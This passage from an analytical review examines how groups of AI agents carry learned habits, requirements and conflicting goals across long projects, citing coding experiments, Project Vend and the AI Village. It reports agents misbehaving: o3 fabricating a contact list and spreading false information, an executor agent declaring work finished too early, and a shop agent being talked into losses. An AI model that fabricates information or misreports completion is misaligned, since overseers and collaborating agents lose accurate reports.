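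Agents can also write such instructions themselves. Anthropic had an agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description to help other agents avoid its mistakes. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. Agents without memory can therefore still have routines, because written instructions can pass on what earlier agents learned.

Anthropic does not report what happened when a tool changed, which is the part of this example that matters most for the prediction. Researchers could find out by fixing a fault that required a workaround, then checking whether agents with the old tool description still used the workaround after the tool's replies showed it was unnecessary.

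Groups of agents can also develop shared habits that nobody wrote down. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents from a larger group and had both choose a name from a list. The agents earned a reward when they chose the same name, and each remembered only its own recent rounds. Whole groups came to use one name, although no agent could see the group or had been told to create a convention. A small number of agents that always chose a different name could sometimes make the whole group switch.

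The agents learned this convention from experience, and it belongs to the group more than to any one agent. But one name worked as well as another, so keeping the convention did no harm. Researchers could test whether the group would keep a harmful convention by raising the reward for a different name after the agents had settled on one, much as Egidi and Narduzzo changed the hands they gave their card players. The agents would need to know about the new reward, or they would be keeping the old name only because they lacked information.

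The evidence shows that agents can store and share what they have learned. The prediction that they keep using a procedure after it stops helping remains mostly untested. Most of the repetition in published traces has simpler causes, such as software that requires a reply, an unclear assignment, or a model that fails to use information in its context.

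## Whether groups of agents keep a long task and its competing goals in view

Stored notes matter more as a task gets longer, because no single agent's history can hold the whole project. A project that runs for days may pass through hundreds of agents, and each has to rely on a message, a summary or a file to learn what the customer wants. Groups did far worse than single agents on the Minecraft planning tasks, though these took only a few steps. Yet two companies have kept large groups of agents working on one program for a week or more, and the programs mostly worked.

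### How requirements disappear over many handoffs

Suppose the requirement that buyers can order without an account passes through ten handoffs, and each handoff keeps it with probability 0.95. The probability that it survives all ten is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Now add a check after each handoff that catches 70% of the losses. The chance of losing the requirement at any one handoff falls from 5% to 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5%, and the probability that it survives becomes

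0.985^10 ≈ 0.86

The candle shop has three such requirements, including the ones about tax and stock. All three survive about 21% of the time without the check and 64% with it.

These figures assume that losses at different handoffs are independent and that the check catches every kind of loss equally often. Real errors violate both assumptions. Agents that run on the same model tend to drop the same vaguely worded requirements. If half the requirements are so clear that no agent drops them, and the rest have a 10% chance of loss at each handoff, the loss at the first handoff still averages 5%. After ten handoffs, however, all the clear requirements remain but only 35% of the vague ones do. A check that runs on the same model may also overlook the vague requirements. Errors can also build on each other, because agents that have lost a requirement go on to write code and tests without it.

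*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured how success declines with the number of steps. It tested nine models, most of them from 2024, working alone on synthetic tasks. In the most realistic task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each link to find the next one. If every link had the same independent chance of success, an agent that completes 8 links 87% of the time would complete 16 links 76% of the time (0.87 × 0.87). The last column of the table gives this prediction for the three largest open models.

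| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | 16 links if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |

All three did much worse than independence predicts. But the percentages are consistent with only 15 runs each, and two smaller models did better at 16 links than at 8.

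Across all of Mittal's tasks, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The drop may come from early errors carrying forward rather than from agents getting worse at the steps themselves. If an agent is tracking account balances, for example, one wrong balance makes later ones wrong even when the agent handles every later entry correctly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes agents as having little ability to detect and undo an early error.

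Shortening the history made the decline steeper. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when agents kept the full conversation, and by about 50% when they kept only recent messages and a record of the current state. A handoff between agents also shortens the history, so groups may show the same effect, but Mittal did not test groups.

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) studies groups of agents and reports that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% as their behavior drifts. These numbers come from a simulation, so they depend on Rath's assumptions and are not measurements of working agents. Part of the result is also circular, because Rath identifies drifting groups by an index that includes human interventions and disagreement between agents, then finds that drifting groups have more of both.

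### Coding projects that ran for weeks

The best evidence that large groups of agents can keep working together on a long task comes from Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents. Both companies published accounts of long coding projects in early 2026. They were reporting on their own technology, without comparison groups, so the accounts show that this can work but not how often it does.

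Cursor's first arrangement, which Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, failed quickly. Agents of equal rank used a shared file to see what the others were doing and claim tasks, and each had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents together got about as much done as two or three. A method without locks reduced the waiting, but the agents still tended to make small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts.

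The engineers then gave the agents separate roles, as Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases*. A planner set out the work, an executor was responsible for completing it, workers carried out the parts, and a judge decided whether another round was necessary. This solved many of the problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. In the next version, the executor also did the planning and ran continuously. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished too early. Lin attributes this to the executor having too many jobs at once, from research and planning to reviewing and merging code.

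In the final arrangement, a root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Workers know only their own task. When they finish, they send the planner a note with their results, concerns and any departures from the plan. If the candle shop's checkout coder had reported in such a note that adding a password departed from its assignment, the manager could have checked the change against the customer's request and saved the order form.

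Hundreds of agents at Cursor worked on a web browser for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. The company didn't intend the browser for outside use and expected it to have faults. Another project moved Cursor's own product to a different software framework and took over three weeks. The new code passed the automated tests but still needed careful review. Lin reported in January that even agents with separate roles needed periodic fresh starts because they drifted or developed tunnel vision.

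At first, the engineers required perfect code before every change. One small error could then halt the whole group, and many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin reports that when the engineers relaxed the rule, the error rate stayed small and constant. This can happen if agents keep repairing old errors. If they add 50 errors an hour and fix half of all outstanding errors each hour, the total levels off at about 100, where they fix as many as they add. The handoff calculation gives a worse result because it doesn't allow for anyone recovering a lost requirement.

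In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports a success with a simpler arrangement. Sixteen agents at Anthropic, with no orchestrator, wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Each agent chose its own task, and when it finished, the software started a new agent with an empty history. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most standard collections.

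Like the arrangement that failed at Cursor, this one had agents of equal rank claim tasks with locks. But Carlini's agents created a separate file for each task they claimed, so they didn't have to wait for access to one shared list. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. The models and projects also differed, so the locks may only partly explain the different results.

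The group got stuck when it reached the Linux kernel. Until then, the agents could work on separate failing tests or programs. Building the kernel was one large task, so every agent hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' repairs, much as the self-organizing teams studied by Mieczkowski and colleagues overwrote one another's files. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to build the rest. This gave each agent different faults to fix, and the group made progress again.

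The repair supports the organizational view because Carlini changed how the work was divided but kept the same model. The model also mattered, since its predecessor, Opus 4.5, could produce a working compiler but not one that could build large programs.

Late in the project, agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so Carlini introduced stricter automatic tests for every change. A new agent didn't need to know why an old feature mattered, because a test would fail if the feature broke. Li, Ma and colleagues similarly recommend storing and enforcing safety rules outside the agents' conversation. Even with the tests, Carlini writes, new features and repairs frequently broke older features, and the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

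New agents in both projects could read the program itself, and Carlini's could also read progress notes and run the tests, so neither project depended on a long chain of summaries. If ten agents each read the original requirement and have a 5% chance of overlooking it, the tenth is as likely to follow it as the first. The chance that at least one overlooks it is still 40%, but the others can repair the damage.

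### Goals without a test suite

Groups of agents have had more trouble with goals that have no such tests, such as running a shop or raising money for charity. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), another company report, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices. In the first phase it worked alone, lost money and let employees talk it into selling goods at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it newer models, better tools and a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had the final say on financial decisions.

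Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic changed their prompts.

The shop expanded to three cities, and losing weeks became rare. Anthropic suspects this happened despite the manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its weaknesses. Other research also suggests that a supervising agent helps more when it is trained for the role. In the single-agent experiments of Shen, Gong and colleagues, a supervisor improved results by 1.84 points without special training and by 6.66 points with it.

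Anthropic gives more credit to procedures, such as having Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Adding a separate agent for custom clothing also helped, perhaps because the two agents had clearly different jobs. These changes overlapped with the introduction of newer models, so it is unclear how much each one contributed to profits. The shop also remained easy to exploit. When the Wall Street Journal tested it in its newsroom, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days and profits collapsed, according to the journalist's account in To Vima.

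The AI Village gave groups of agents even broader goals. Between April and December 2025, its organizers set 16 goals for 19 models from several companies. Each agent had its own computer and memory, and the agents coordinated through a group chat. In the failure that wasted the most time, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people for an event. The other agents accepted that the list existed, and each wasted more than eight hours on it. The organizers removed o3 after it had spread false information for months.

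The agents still raised about $2,000 for charity, brought 23 people to an event in a park and recruited 39 people for an experiment, although they forgot to include a control group. Newer models stayed on task much better. The older o3 repeatedly left its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, while GPT-5.2 did not. This favors the explanation that weak models caused the failures, but the organizers also changed the agents' guidance over the year. When they gave a few of the goals to a single agent, it typically did about as well as the whole group. They caution that the Village shows what agents can do and is not a controlled measurement.

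A second fundraiser in 2026 brought in only $510. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes this mainly to a smaller human audience, so the lower total doesn't mean that the newer agents were worse. But the agents also directed most of their promotion at other AI agents. One Claude Opus agent wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for agents, which had little to do with finding donors.

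One agent's memory from that fundraiser is a rare record of a note's meaning changing. Gemini 3.1 had found that agents on a social network were talking in circles, so it listed some discussions to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, it kept the instruction to avoid them but changed the reason to the danger of "context collapse within the simulation". This happened even though the agent was only passing notes to itself.

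### Whether agents serve conflicting targets in turn

None of these long projects clearly shows sequential attention, the factory's pattern of alternating between its spending and accident targets. The office shop comes closest to a test, because Claudius had to make a profit but also tended to accommodate its customers. Sequential attention would have made the agents stricter after a bad week and more generous again after complaints. Instead, they replaced discounts with other forms of generosity, such as refunds and credits, and there seems to have been no period in which profit came first. However, Anthropic reports only overall changes, which could hide a weekly pattern.

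The agents building Cursor's browser at first neglected speed, rather than alternating between it and another goal, because they had not been told it was a goal. The engineers took for granted that the browser had to be reasonably fast, but their instructions focused on technical standards and faults. The agents worked on obscure features that few websites use, and balanced speed against their other goals only after the engineers stated this requirement and enforced time limits.

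In the compiler project, two stated requirements did conflict. The compiler was supposed to work without any other compiler, and it had to produce a version of Linux that starts. For one type of processor, the code for an early stage of starting Linux has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60. To get a working system, the agents had it call GCC for that stage. They gave up independence there lastingly rather than alternating between the two requirements. Carlini also put one agent in charge of the compiler's speed and another in charge of the efficiency of the code it produced. Cyert and March described firms that separate goals in this way, but here a person assigned them.

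These cases fit neglect, substitution and one-time sacrifice better than sequential attention. They don't refute the prediction, because none of the accounts shows, round by round, how a group with two stated targets responds when it misses one.

A simulated candle shop could provide such a record. Suppose the agents control how long the shop uses a stored copy of a page before making a new one. With a longer interval, pages load faster but the shop displays sold-out candles for longer. The customer sets targets of an average loading time of at most one second and at most ten orders a week for sold-out candles. After each simulated week, the group receives both results and can change the interval.

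A group that trades off the two targets also reacts when it misses one, so swings in the interval would not be enough to identify sequential attention. The experimenters could test whether a group's reaction to one target depends on the other by reporting a loading time of 1.4 seconds to every group, but telling half of them that the shop had 2 orders for sold-out candles and the other half that it had 9. A group that weighs both targets should lengthen the interval less if told 9, because that is already close to the limit, while a group with sequential attention should make about the same change in both cases.

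| Explanation | Change after slow pages, with 2 or 9 bad orders | Following weeks | If every prompt repeats both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential attention | About the same | The interval swings back after bad orders exceed ten | The swings continue |
| Trade-off | Smaller with 9 | The interval settles where it meets both targets | Little changes |
| Forgetting | About the same | One target keeps failing without a response | The group responds to both targets |
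| Order of messages | Depends on which result comes last | The interval follows the latest message | The swings continue until both results arrive in one message |

The experimenters would need many runs of each version, and a single agent with the same targets for comparison. In some runs, it should be impossible to meet both targets. A group that trades them off should then settle on a compromise, while a group with sequential attention should keep switching between them until the experiment ends.
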